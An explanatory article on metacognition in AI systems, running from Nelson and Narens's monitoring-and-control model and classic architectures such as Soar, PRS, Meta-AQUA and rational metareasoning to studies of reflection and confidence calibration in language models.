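# Metacognition and reflective agent architectures in AI research

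## What does it mean for an AI system to monitor and control its own reasoning?

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. The American developmental psychologist John Flavell named it in the 1970s and used the term for both what people know about their own cognition and the control they exert over it. People engage in metacognition when they notice that one topic is harder to learn than another, or feel that they should check a fact before accepting it.

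Computer scientists borrowed the word "metacognition" for programs that assess their own reasoning and use the assessment to change what they do next. Early examples date from the 1980s, and the idea became popular for language models, the technology behind chatbots, around 2023. A system with some signal that its answer may be wrong can look something up, try again or ask a person instead of just going ahead. A scheduled reflective governance routine is more formal. The agent stops work at fixed times to review its goals, rules and past conduct, and any resulting change must be recorded and approved. Whether this adds anything to metacognition depends on what metacognition is, and AI researchers who study it disagree about that.

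### Two levels, two flows

The usual starting point is a model from memory research. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a working model of the object level. Monitoring sends information about the object level's progress up to the meta level. Control sends information down, causing the object level to start, continue or stop an action. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking provides no information about the other end, so control needs to be paired with monitoring.

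The relation is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta level. Two heads of department who discuss their departments exchange information, but neither is "meta" to the other. Nelson and Narens also describe a "spylike" mechanism, which receives information about a system but has no power over it. A program that prints a confidence score is spylike in this sense if nobody and nothing acts on the score.

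Nelson and Narens give the example of a student preparing for an exam, who sets a target level of mastery, judges how well they have learned each item, and decides whether to keep studying. In one of their experiments, students followed this process but got only 49% right on the test, even though they had been told to study each item until they were sure of perfect recall. Their monitoring guided their control, but the monitoring was inaccurate. Each student had only one chance to study each item, so this may not hold for longer study. Nelson and Narens therefore treat introspection as an optician treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions need to be measured.

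Ackerman and Thompson (2017) extend the distinction between monitoring and control from memory to reasoning. They describe monitoring as assessing how well a task will go, is going or has gone, and control as starting, ending or changing the effort spent on it.

### Models, agents and an order for gloves

A language model takes in text and produces text, having learned from an enormous body of writing which words tend to follow which. It has no memory from one call to the next. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says that it "answers one prompt and stops". A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through training to write out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. This training is typically reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

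An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, memory and instructions to carry out multi-step tasks. For example, when the model outputs a request for a web search, software called the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the loop repeats. The scaffold also stores the agent's memory and determines when the run ends. The terminology is unsettled. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, while the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for all the code around the model. The difference doesn't matter for metacognition, so this section uses "scaffold" for both.

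Suppose a company has an agent that buys its supplies. The agent has a monthly budget, a list of approved suppliers and a payment card, and the stockroom needs 40 boxes of disposable gloves. Supplier A charges $9 a box. Supplier B charges $70 a case, and its web page does not give the number of boxes in a case. The model assumes ten, works out $7 a box and picks B.

All of that is object-level work. For monitoring, the scaffold then asks the model how likely the price comparison is to be right, and the model returns 55% and lists the case size as a guess. For control, the scaffold applies a rule that no order goes out below 80%, so it holds the order and has the agent email supplier B to ask about the case size. If B replies that a case holds six boxes, its price comes to nearly $12 a box and the order goes to A.

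The same language model did both the comparing and the judging here, which is fine because the levels are roles and one program can fill both. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) sets out this functional reading most plainly. Its test is whether information about a system's own states and outputs serves to regulate what the system generates later. That regulation may happen in the model, in the scaffold, or across tools, users and organisations. This reading also answers the worry that the word "metacognition" implies a human mind in the machine, since the purchasing agent needs no inner life to hold up an order because of that 55%.

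Nelson and Narens were modelling memory, so their diagram had little need for an outside world. Agents do need one, so Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, add a ground level below the other two levels. For the purchasing agent, the ground level is the suppliers' websites, the card and the gloves. Reasoning controls what happens there, and metareasoning (reasoning about which computations to perform, and when to stop and act) controls the reasoning. The most basic metareasoning decision is whether to act now or keep thinking.

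### Feedback, learning to learn, and text that sounds reflective

Not every correction is metacognition, and the ground level helps show why. Suppose supplier B's site rejects an order because the postcode is missing, and the agent fills it in and resubmits. The agent has fixed a mistake using information from the world about the order, without assessing its own reasoning. If it then worked out why its preparation had skipped the postcode, and prepared later orders differently, that would be metacognition. Cox, Mohammad and colleagues describe metacognition's effect on behaviour as indirect, because it improves performance by improving the agent's thinking.

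Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the line tighter, writing that "mere self-monitoring and error-correction is not enough". Their reason is cost. Correcting every answer after the fact is expensive, and they want a controller that sends effort in advance to the cases that need it. Suppose a system can handle each case $x_i$ in one of several modes $c_i$ (a quick model, a slow model, an email to a human), and a controller $\pi$ picks the mode. In slightly simplified notation, the system should minimise

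$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{c_i\sim\pi}\big[\text{loss}(x_i,c_i)+\alpha\,\text{cost}(c_i)\big]+\beta\,\lVert\pi\rVert$$

where the loss measures how bad the result is, the cost is the price of the mode, and the last term is the overhead of the controller itself; $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how heavily the two kinds of expense weigh. A controller that always picks the same mode has no overhead and is no metacognition at all. A real one has to pay for itself through savings on particular cases. Emailing the supplier costs the company a day, which is sensible when the case size is a guess and silly for an order the agent has placed every month for a year.

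This works better as design advice than as a definition. Nelson and Narens count a confidence judgment made after an answer as monitoring, and its timing seems no good reason to exclude it.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, also has two levels, with an outer algorithm that improves an inner learning algorithm over many episodes. Because of this similarity, the survey *Modeling Human Behavior Part I* (2022) treats it alongside meta-reasoning. Developers could train the purchasing agent on thousands of supplier catalogues until it picked up new ones very quickly, yet it might still have no way to assess a single price comparison. Meta-learning and meta-reasoning can overlap. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) defines a process in which a system uses knowledge of its own capabilities to plan what to learn, evaluates its progress and revises the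 plan. This process involves monitoring and control, with learning as the object-level task. The definition applies whether the agent carries out the process itself or a mechanism programmed by humans does so from outside.

The most important confusion about current systems is treating text that describes monitoring as evidence that monitoring took place. Reasoning models often include phrases like "wait" and "let me check" in their chains of thought. The purchasing agent might write that it should double-check the case size, state again that a case holds ten boxes, and order from B.

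Reflection that leaves the answer unchanged seems to be common. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and located every point in the working where a model reached a candidate answer. They counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

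The 90% figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a good check also leaves a correct answer unchanged, and the count misses any mistake that a model catches before it reaches a first candidate. The small gain in accuracy is stronger evidence. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, reached much the same view by labelling 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, mostly with an automatic annotator. They split "reflection" into four activities: checking earlier steps, considering what would have happened otherwise, tracing the cause of an error, and changing strategy. The double-checks that follow an answer were overwhelmingly checks of earlier steps, and they were shallow. The proportions are rough, because the annotator agreed less well with human experts on some of the rarer kinds of reflection.

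Reflective text is not always for show. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict its final answer partway through the working. They compared these with a second language model that read only the text. On fairly easy general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text-reading model could, so much of the written deliberation was for show. On graduate-level science questions, the two methods' predictions for DeepSeek-R1 improved nearly in step. The contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker for the other large model, GPT-OSS. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed a large internal shift, which suggests that a "wait" often does reflect real uncertainty. Results were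 inconsistent on whether it comes at the moment of the shift.

Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model's written reasoning once the probe's confidence was high enough. This cut the text by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, at similar accuracy. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the probe monitors and the stopping rule controls, so together they form a complete metacognitive loop, which can run without the model writing any reflective words. The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may well differ in newer ones. There is still reason for caution about the text. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, treats written reasoning as behaviour to study, not as a faithful readout of the underlying computation.

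### No agreed definition, and three questions instead

Researchers use the word "metacognition" for nearly all of these things. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the work on language models, reports that "consensus is lacking" and that the term often means little more than a model revising its output. The uses it lists include Lu and colleagues' "metacognitive confidence", which they define as a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Fleig-Goldstein defines "meta-reflection" as the capacity to keep performance up by changing strategy when a task's constraints change, and requires observable signs of the change. A purchasing agent that is 55% confident in its comparison and orders anyway might well meet the first definition but fails the second.

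Some definitions of metacognition don't require both monitoring and control. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) describes systems that "self-monitor and/or regulate resources", so a system that only monitors itself would qualify. Liu and colleagues adopt a broad view that includes every use of the term, which is reasonable for a survey but not much help for deciding whether a particular system does what its makers claim. For that purpose, it is better to require both monitoring and control, and to ask of each claim what the system monitors, how we know, and whether the result changes what the system does.

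A system often monitors less than the claim suggests. The purchasing agent's 55% applies only to a price comparison, not to whether the company needs 40 boxes of gloves or whether buying from B breaks a rule. An agent could be excellent at the first kind of judgment and hopeless at the other two.

The 55% is text the model produced, and it might reflect something about the model's internal state or might just be the sort of number people write in such places. Settling this takes outside evidence, such as a record of how often the agent is right when it gives a figure like that, or a reading of its activations like the one Boppana and colleagues took. The students with their 49% were badly wrong even though they had access to their own minds.

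A fairly direct way to test the last question is to change the monitoring signal, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes. If the agent places the same order whether the score is 55% or 95%, the score has no effect on that decision. Even when the behaviour does change, it may not improve. Chuprov and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that a classifier that accurately detects its own errors can perform worse overall if it has nothing better to put in place of the labels it rejects. The purchasing agent could email the supplier. Without that option, correctly doubting that a case holds ten boxes would only have led it to guess another number.

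## How did AI systems reason about their own reasoning before language models?

Before language models, researchers had two main ideas for getting a program to manage its own thinking. One was to have the program work out whether more thinking was worth the time and computation it would take. The other was to have the program check for signs that its reasoning had gone wrong or got stuck, and respond to them. Programs of both kinds were running by the end of the 1980s.

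### The value of a computation

A chess program that spends longer on one move has less time for later ones. Rational metareasoning handles this trade-off by treating each computation as an action that takes time, which the program should perform only if it expects the benefit to outweigh the time used. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), the decision analyst J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good arrived at this idea independently in 1968, and Good wanted to use it to control chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at Berkeley and Eric Horvitz at Stanford developed it in the late 1980s.

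A computation changes nothing in the outside world, so it can only help by changing which action the program picks. If $U(a)$ is the program's current estimate of how good action $a$ is, and $U_c(a)$ is its estimate after computation $c$, then the value of the computation is

$$\text{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U_c(a)\big]-\max_a U(a)-\text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is the program's estimate of how good its choice will be if it computes before acting. The second is how good its choice would be if it acted now.

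Suppose a game program values its best move at 10 and another move at 9. Looking further ahead would show the second move to be worth 13 with probability 0.25 and about 7.67 otherwise. (These average 9, as they must if 9 was a fair estimate.) If the program acts now, it gets 10. If it looks ahead, it switches to the second move and gets 13 a quarter of the time, and otherwise plays the first move and gets 10. That averages 10.75, an expected gain of 0.75. If the penalty for looking ahead is 0.3, the program comes out 0.45 ahead and should do it. If the penalty is 1, the program would lose 0.25 and should play the first move immediately.

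Uncertainty justifies further computation only if the result could change the program's decision. If looking ahead would show the rival move to be worth either 9.9 or 8.1, the program would make the same move either way, so looking ahead is a waste. The purchasing agent's rule that no order goes out below 80% confidence doesn't account for this, so it would hold up an order even if no plausible case size could change which supplier was cheaper.

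Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied the same thinking to medicine, where an exact calculation may take longer than the patient can wait. A longer calculation gives a more precise answer, but the answer loses value as the patient goes untreated. The program should therefore stop when the net value peaks, even if more calculation would still improve the answer. If the patient suddenly gets worse, the peak comes sooner, and a crude method that makes quick early progress can beat a slower one that would eventually do better. Horvitz supported this argument with sketched curves and no measurements.

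The measurements came two years later in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989), which considers a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Using one needlessly could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, while leaving respiratory failure untreated risks cardiac arrest. Weighing these outcomes gives a threshold probability of respiratory failure, above which the program should recommend the ventilator.

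The program calculates that probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. It starts with a lower and an upper bound and gradually narrows the gap between them. In a typical run on a computer of the day, the gap halved about every 36 seconds, to roughly 0.25 after 72 seconds. A gap of that size may well be small enough to settle the recommendation. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and the bounds are 0.4 and 0.65, further computing cannot change it. In sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that the calculation could cross the threshold well before it finished, though they described these results as preliminary.

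### The cost of deciding what to compute

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. A program could spend time deciding how long to think, then more time deciding how long to spend on that decision, and so on forever. Horvitz proposed limiting the effort spent on metareasoning and finding a suitable limit by experiment or rule of thumb.

Even one level of metareasoning can be very hard to do perfectly. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a newspaper company with limited time to improve its delivery routes in three cities. The company knows exactly how much money each extra hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the best plan is to spend three on one city and two on another, saving 2.5. With six hours, the best plan is to drop both cities and spend all the time on the third,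 saving 4.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this kind of problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every large case efficiently. The problem would be easy if each extra hour spent on a city always brought less improvement than the hour before, but many algorithms have a setup phase in which nothing improves. They also studied a program that must choose one action and can test its options first. Choosing the best first test is NP-hard, even when each option can be tested only once and can only turn out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

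So the people who built these systems used approximations. The most common was to value each computation as if it were the last one before acting, as the formula above does. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition of a computation's value, which also includes the benefit of continuing optimally afterwards.

The one-step approximation tends to stop too early. Suppose again that the known move is worth 10 and the rival 9, but now each look ahead raises or lowers the rival's estimate by 0.8 with equal probability. One look can raise it to 9.8 at most, which wouldn't change the move, so the program estimates no gain from looking and plays at once. Two looks would raise the estimate to 10.6 with probability 0.25, for an expected gain of 0.15. If each look subtracts 0.02 from the result and the program stops after a bad first look, looking subtracts only 0.03 on average,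 so the program should have looked before playing.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule favours computing, so does the best possible policy, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. In a simulated choice among 25 options, the rule soon stopped improving as the penalty for each computation fell, because it quickly reached a point where no single computation could change the choice. A "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further computations about the same option, did better than every other method they tried.

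They also found that, surprisingly, the best policy sometimes uses more computation on a decision than the decision is worth. If the evidence for two options keeps returning to even, one more computation is as worthwhile as it was at the start, because the resources already used can't be recovered. Very long runs like this are rare, and the average number of computations stays bounded.

The one-step approximation worked well in games. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) showed that it does not hold in general, but they used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program repeatedly ran the computation with the highest net value until none had a positive net value, then made its move. It soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that searches a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that can't affect the result.

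Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, tested an improved version of the metareasoning program against alpha-beta search. With alpha-beta searching to depth 2, each program won eight games, but Russell's examined 9,280 positions and alpha-beta 44,866. With alpha-beta at depth 6, Russell's program won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions to alpha-beta's 4,640,323, about a sixtieth as many. These tournaments were small, and the position counts overstate the metareasoning program's advantage because they leave out the time it spent choosing which position to examine.

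Hay and colleagues tried the approach in Go against UCT, a search method used in strong Go programs of the time. UCT comes from the mathematics of slot machines, where every trial costs real money. A simulated game takes the same computation however bad the move, so UCT simulates poor-looking moves too rarely. It also has no rule for when to stop. They replaced it with a value-of-computation rule for the first move of each simulation, and let the program save unused simulations for later turns. On a small 9×9 board, over 1,000 games per setting, the new version won up to 64% of games against the old one, doing best with an intermediate budget of 10,000 simulations per move. Stopping early led to poor moves when the budget was very small, and saving simulations for later brought little benefit when it was very large.

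Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, concluded that deciding how to think is often harder than solving the problem itself, and suggested leaving more of the work to the designer. The designer looks for the best program that a given machine could run in a given environment, rather than the best computation at every moment. The program may think crudely, as long as no other program would do better overall. The older cost-benefit view has also carried over to language models and agents, for example in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026).

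### What Soar does when it gets stuck

A program that weighs up computations needs information about which ones are available and roughly what they might reveal. Soar addresses the more basic problem of what a program should do when it lacks the knowledge to choose its next step. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of machinery for memory, decisions and learning to which programmers add knowledge about particular tasks. It began in 1983 as John Laird's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, and he developed it with Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom.

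A Soar agent keeps its current situation and goals in working memory and its knowledge of how to act in if-then rules. On each cycle, some rules propose actions, others rank the proposals, and Soar carries out the winner. If the rules don't produce a clear winner, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate, a separate area of working memory that contains the reason for the impasse. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, treat this as the point where metareasoning starts.

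For example, a Soar agent playing chess may get past the openings it has memorised and have several legal moves, with no rule that prefers one of them. This is an impasse, and Soar creates a substate to resolve it. In the substate, the agent tries out the moves on internal copies of the board, compares the resulting positions and picks a move, after which the substate disappears. Soar also turns the successful reasoning into a new rule, so the agent can move in a similar position later without reaching an impasse.

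In the terms of the previous section, Soar monitors whether its rules have settled the next step, and controls its reasoning by switching all of it to whatever is blocking that step. Researchers have built more than a hundred systems this way. Most solve puzzles or toy problems, but one partly reproduced a commercial program for configuring computers, and others flew simulated US military aircraft in a 48-hour training exercise in 1997. The exercise was a serious test of Soar as a whole, but we can't tell from it how much the impasses contributed, because the agents also relied on large amounts of hand-written tactical knowledge.

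An impasse indicates missing knowledge but does not reveal wrong knowledge. If a Soar version of the purchasing agent had an incorrect rule that a case always holds ten boxes, it would apply the rule, choose supplier B, and place the order without reaching an impasse.

### Programs with access to their own workings

Soar monitors only a few facts about its own processing. At about the same time, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith designed a programming language, 3-Lisp, in which a program could examine practically everything about its own execution.

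Normally, a program has no access to the interpreter, the software that runs it. A 3-Lisp program can call a "reflective" procedure that runs at the interpreter's level. This procedure receives the expression the interpreter was working on, the current values of the program's variables, and a representation of the remaining work. It can change any of these before the program resumes. Halfway through a long calculation, for example, it could discard the remaining work and return a rough answer. The interpreter is also a program, which another interpreter could run, so in principle there are endless levels, but 3-Lisp creates a level only when a program needs it.

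Smith's 3-Lisp was a programming language, so it had no test score. It defined precisely what it could mean for a program to have access to its own workings. Monitoring also requires checking whether a calculation is going well, and 3-Lisp leaves the programmer to write that part.

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) applied similar ideas to agents acting in real time. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed it at the research institute SRI International in the 1980s. A PRS agent has beliefs about the world, goals, a library of plans, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. Some of its plans, called metalevel plans, are about its own reasoning. For instance, if three plans would achieve the same goal, the agent can use a metalevel plan to compare them and choose one. A PRS agent therefore monitors its own goals, intentions and candidate plans, and can change which plans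 it follows and in what order. Its developers applied it to handling faults in the Space Shuttle's thrusters.

Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), who propose their own reflective agent in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, call this "a rather reductive notion of reflection". A PRS agent can pass on a record of what it was just doing, but it has no model of itself as an agent in a wider situation. I don't think that matters much for choosing between plans.

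It matters more if the agent must judge whether its goals are right. Few researchers have pursued even the limited version. Lewis and Sarkadi cite a survey of agent designs descended from PRS that found only one paper that implemented reflection.

### Explaining a failure and choosing what to learn

Soar and PRS mostly use metareasoning to decide what to do next. Meta-AQUA, which Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram built at Georgia Tech in the 1990s, used it to decide what to learn. The program read short stories and tried to explain anything surprising in them. In one story, a police dog at an airport barks at a suitcase. According to Meta-AQUA's knowledge, dogs bark at living things that threaten them, so it flagged the event as anomalous and produced a wrong explanation. Later in the story, the dog turns out to have detected drugs.

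Meta-AQUA kept a trace of its reasoning as it read. When an explanation failed, it compared the trace with a library of failure patterns to find the cause, such as a missing fact or a concept that was too narrow. It then set learning goals, such as broadening its concept of what dogs bark at and storing the new explanation where it could find it again. A planner then ordered the learning methods, because one method can undo the work of another.

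Cox and Ram tested whether Meta-AQUA's learning goals mattered by removing them, so that each failure triggered a learning method directly. The program did significantly better with the goals than without them. Running the learning methods in an arbitrary order could leave it worse off than not learning at all. This is better evidence for metacognition than we have for most systems of the period, because the comparison removed one metacognitive step and kept the rest of the program. But it comes from a single program reading stories in a narrow domain.

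Cox later led the development of the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture (MIDCA). Its lower cycle interprets the world, sets goals, plans and acts. Its upper cycle applies much the same steps to the lower cycle. For example, if the lower cycle repeatedly fails to find a plan, the upper cycle can change the goal. Laird and colleagues give MIDCA as an example of the hierarchical approach, in which separate modules above ordinary cognition monitor, reason about and modify it.

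In a well-known demonstration, MIDCA builds towers of blocks in a simulated world where an arsonist sets some of them on fire. MIDCA can work out the cause and set a goal of catching the arsonist, so it doesn't have to keep putting out fires. This requires reasoning about the world rather than about its own reasoning, so the demonstration mainly tests the lower cycle.

### The metacognitive loop

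Meta-AQUA's self-examination was built into a story-reading program. Michael Anderson and Don Perlis at the University of Maryland wanted something they could attach to many kinds of system. They were trying to solve brittleness, the tendency of AI programs to break down when something happens that their designers did not anticipate. In *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement*, they argue that an agent should notice when something is wrong, assess the anomaly, and guide a solution into place, a process they call the metacognitive loop.

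The loop notes an anomaly by comparing what the system expected with what happened. It then assesses the anomaly by estimating how serious it is and what probably caused it. Finally, it guides a response by picking a remedy, which might be to ignore the problem, ask for help, or change part of the system.

Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, added the loop to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Their programs learned to find rewards on a small grid, and then the experimenters moved the rewards. An ordinary learner keeps heading for the old place and only gradually unlearns the habit. The loop tracked how much reward the learner was getting and how often. When these fell short of expectations, it could make the learner explore more, or discard what it had learned and start again.

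Learners with the loop coped better with such changes than learners without it. Choosing the right response matters because starting again makes sense after a drastic change but discards useful knowledge after a small one. The result is easier to achieve on a grid than in most real settings, because a grid has few things to monitor and a change in the rewards shows up quickly in the numbers the loop already tracks.

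Perlis's group also used the loop in a dialogue system called ALFRED, which controlled simulated trains. Suppose a user asks ALFRED to send "the Boston train" to New York, and two trains are in Boston. ALFRED picks one, but the user says no and repeats the request. A simpler system would send the same train again, but ALFRED can detect the contradiction, conclude that it chose the wrong train, and send the other one.

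Both of these versions relied on expectations and remedies written for the task. To make the loop more general, the group built ontologies (structured catalogues) of signs of trouble, kinds of failure and kinds of response. *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* describes how they applied these to a simulated autonomous vehicle. In *Ontologies for reasoning about failures in AI systems*, Schmill and colleagues (2007) contrast this approach with earlier systems that learn from models of their own reasoning. Those systems diagnose in more depth which component caused a failure, while the loop is meant to work in any domain.

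### Failures that nobody listed

All of these architectures relied on designers to work out in advance what could go wrong and what to do about it. Soar recognises a fixed set of impasses. A PRS agent has only the metalevel plans a programmer gave it, and Meta-AQUA could find only causes in its library of failure patterns.

The lists can be fairly general. A Soar agent can use anything it knows to resolve an impasse, so programmers don't have to write a response for each one. The metacognitive loop's catalogues include broad categories such as a faulty sensor, and a system that puts an unfamiliar problem in roughly the right category may still respond sensibly. But it has to detect the problem first, which it can only do by comparing events with expectations it already has. A simulated vehicle that monitors only its speed, fuel and arrival time could drive across a garden without detecting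 an anomaly.

Rational metareasoning requires data on how likely each computation is to change the program's estimates, but not a list of failures. Russell's Othello program used statistics from Othello positions, and Horvitz and colleagues measured how quickly the bounds narrowed on their own medical network. For a new game or hospital department, somebody would have to collect new data before the program could determine how long to compute.

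### From cognitive architectures to the 2026 symposium

Work on these architectures has continued alongside language models. The Common Model of Cognition is an attempt to summarize what the designers of several architectures, including Soar, agree on about human-like minds. The original version covers only routine thinking. In 2025, Laird and colleagues proposed extending the model to cover metacognition without adding a separate module. They treat metacognition as ordinary reasoning about the agent's own processing.

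The proposal calls for three additions. Each module, such as memory or perception, should report its status to working memory, for instance that a retrieval failed or that confidence in the result is low. The agent should have an episodic memory that records the contents of its working memory over time. It should also be able to represent imagined situations without confusing them with the real one. Soar already has versions of most of these. The agent still can't inspect its long-term memory directly, which limits what it can know about itself but keeps processing efficient.

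In one example, an agent plays the word game Wordle. Its memory returns "tripe", with a signal that the word is uncommon but very familiar. The agent reasons that it probably knows such a word from an earlier game, so it rules out "tripe" as a past answer. In another example, a robot putting leftovers in a refrigerator opens and closes the door for every item. When its instructor says that it needs to improve, it recalls its actions, finds that it kept returning to the same situation, and learns to leave the door open until it has finished.

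Laird and colleagues offer these as illustrations and report no experiments. The robot also relies on the instructor to point out the problem, so the example doesn't show how an agent would discover an unanticipated fault by itself. Some researchers in this group do add extra modules. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) adds one for metacognitive assessment, linked to another for emotion. Laird and colleagues consider it compatible with their own proposal.

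The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence scheduled a symposium on artificial metacognition, covering both older and newer lines of work, for 5–7 November 2026 in Arlington, Virginia. The programme, *METACOG-26* (2026), lists Laird as a keynote speaker, and its topics include Soar and the Common Model as well as language-model agents and models that criticise other models' output. The organisers trace the meeting to a 2005 symposium that Anderson and Oates edited and a 2008 workshop that led to a book by Cox and Raja.

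Shakarian, one of the organisers, finds that recent research has made the most progress on detecting errors. There is very little work on metareasoning or on controlling how much effort a system uses, the topics Russell, Wefald and Horvitz began with. Shakarian also argues that an error detector makes sense only as part of a larger system. In one system for turning mathematics problems into equations, fewer than half of the detector's alarms were correct (a precision of 0.488), yet the system reached an accuracy of 0.877. An alarm triggers a call to a more powerful language model, so a false alarm does little harm beyond an unnecessary call.

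## How well do language models know their own knowledge and internal states?

The purchasing agent's 55% confidence is useful only if the agent is wrong more often when it gives 55% than when it gives 95%. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's confidence with a record of its right and wrong answers, and recent models do fairly well on such tests. It is much harder to test whether a model can report on its own internal states, and researchers disagree about whether any experiment so far shows that it can.

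### Why calibration is not enough

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove correct, so that 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts a model's $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

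$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0, but its confidence may still be useless.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives a confidence of 70% every time. Model B gives 95% on 60 questions, of which it gets 57 right, and 32.5% on the other 40, of which it gets 13 right. Both have a calibration error of 0. But A's confidence doesn't help identify its 30 wrong answers, while someone who checked only B's 40 low-confidence answers would find 27 of its 30 mistakes.

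B has better metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of it is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. If you pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Every pair is a tie for A, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 27 = 1,539 of them and ties in 57 × 3 + 13 × 27 = 522, so

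$$\text{AUROC}_B=\frac{1539+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 522}{2100}\approx 0.86$$

AUROC is also flawed in that it tends to be higher for models that are good at a task, even if they are no better than others at judging their own answers. This happens because a model judges an answer using the same evidence it used to produce it.

Psychologists correct for this with signal detection theory, which was designed for tasks with two possible answers. Suppose a model has to label film reviews as positive or negative. Its skill at the task is

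$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where the hit rate is the share of positive reviews it labels positive, the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews it labels positive, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, $d'$ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

Meta-d′ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings like the model's. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the model's actual $d'$, so a model with a $d'$ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75. An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information available from the task, and 0 means they carry no information about which answers are right.

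*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) found that the choice of measure can reverse a comparison of metacognition. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judging sentiment scored higher on AUROC than Mistral-Medium-2508 judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing, but lower on M-ratio. Across all the models and tasks tested, AUROC largely rose and fell with $d'$.

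### How informative is a model's confidence?

Servajean and Servajean also provide some of the cleanest M-ratios for recent models. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each of these two-choice tasks used at least 10,000 sentences, and the models rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's ratings captured much, but not all, of the available information about which answers were right.

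The M-ratio doesn't work well for open-ended questions, which are most of what people ask language models. A question like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" involves no choice between two answers, so a researcher has to compute both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from the same table of confidence against correctness. The ratio then comes out near 1 almost regardless of how well the model's confidence tracks correctness. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, had reported M-ratios of this kind and withdrew them for this reason.

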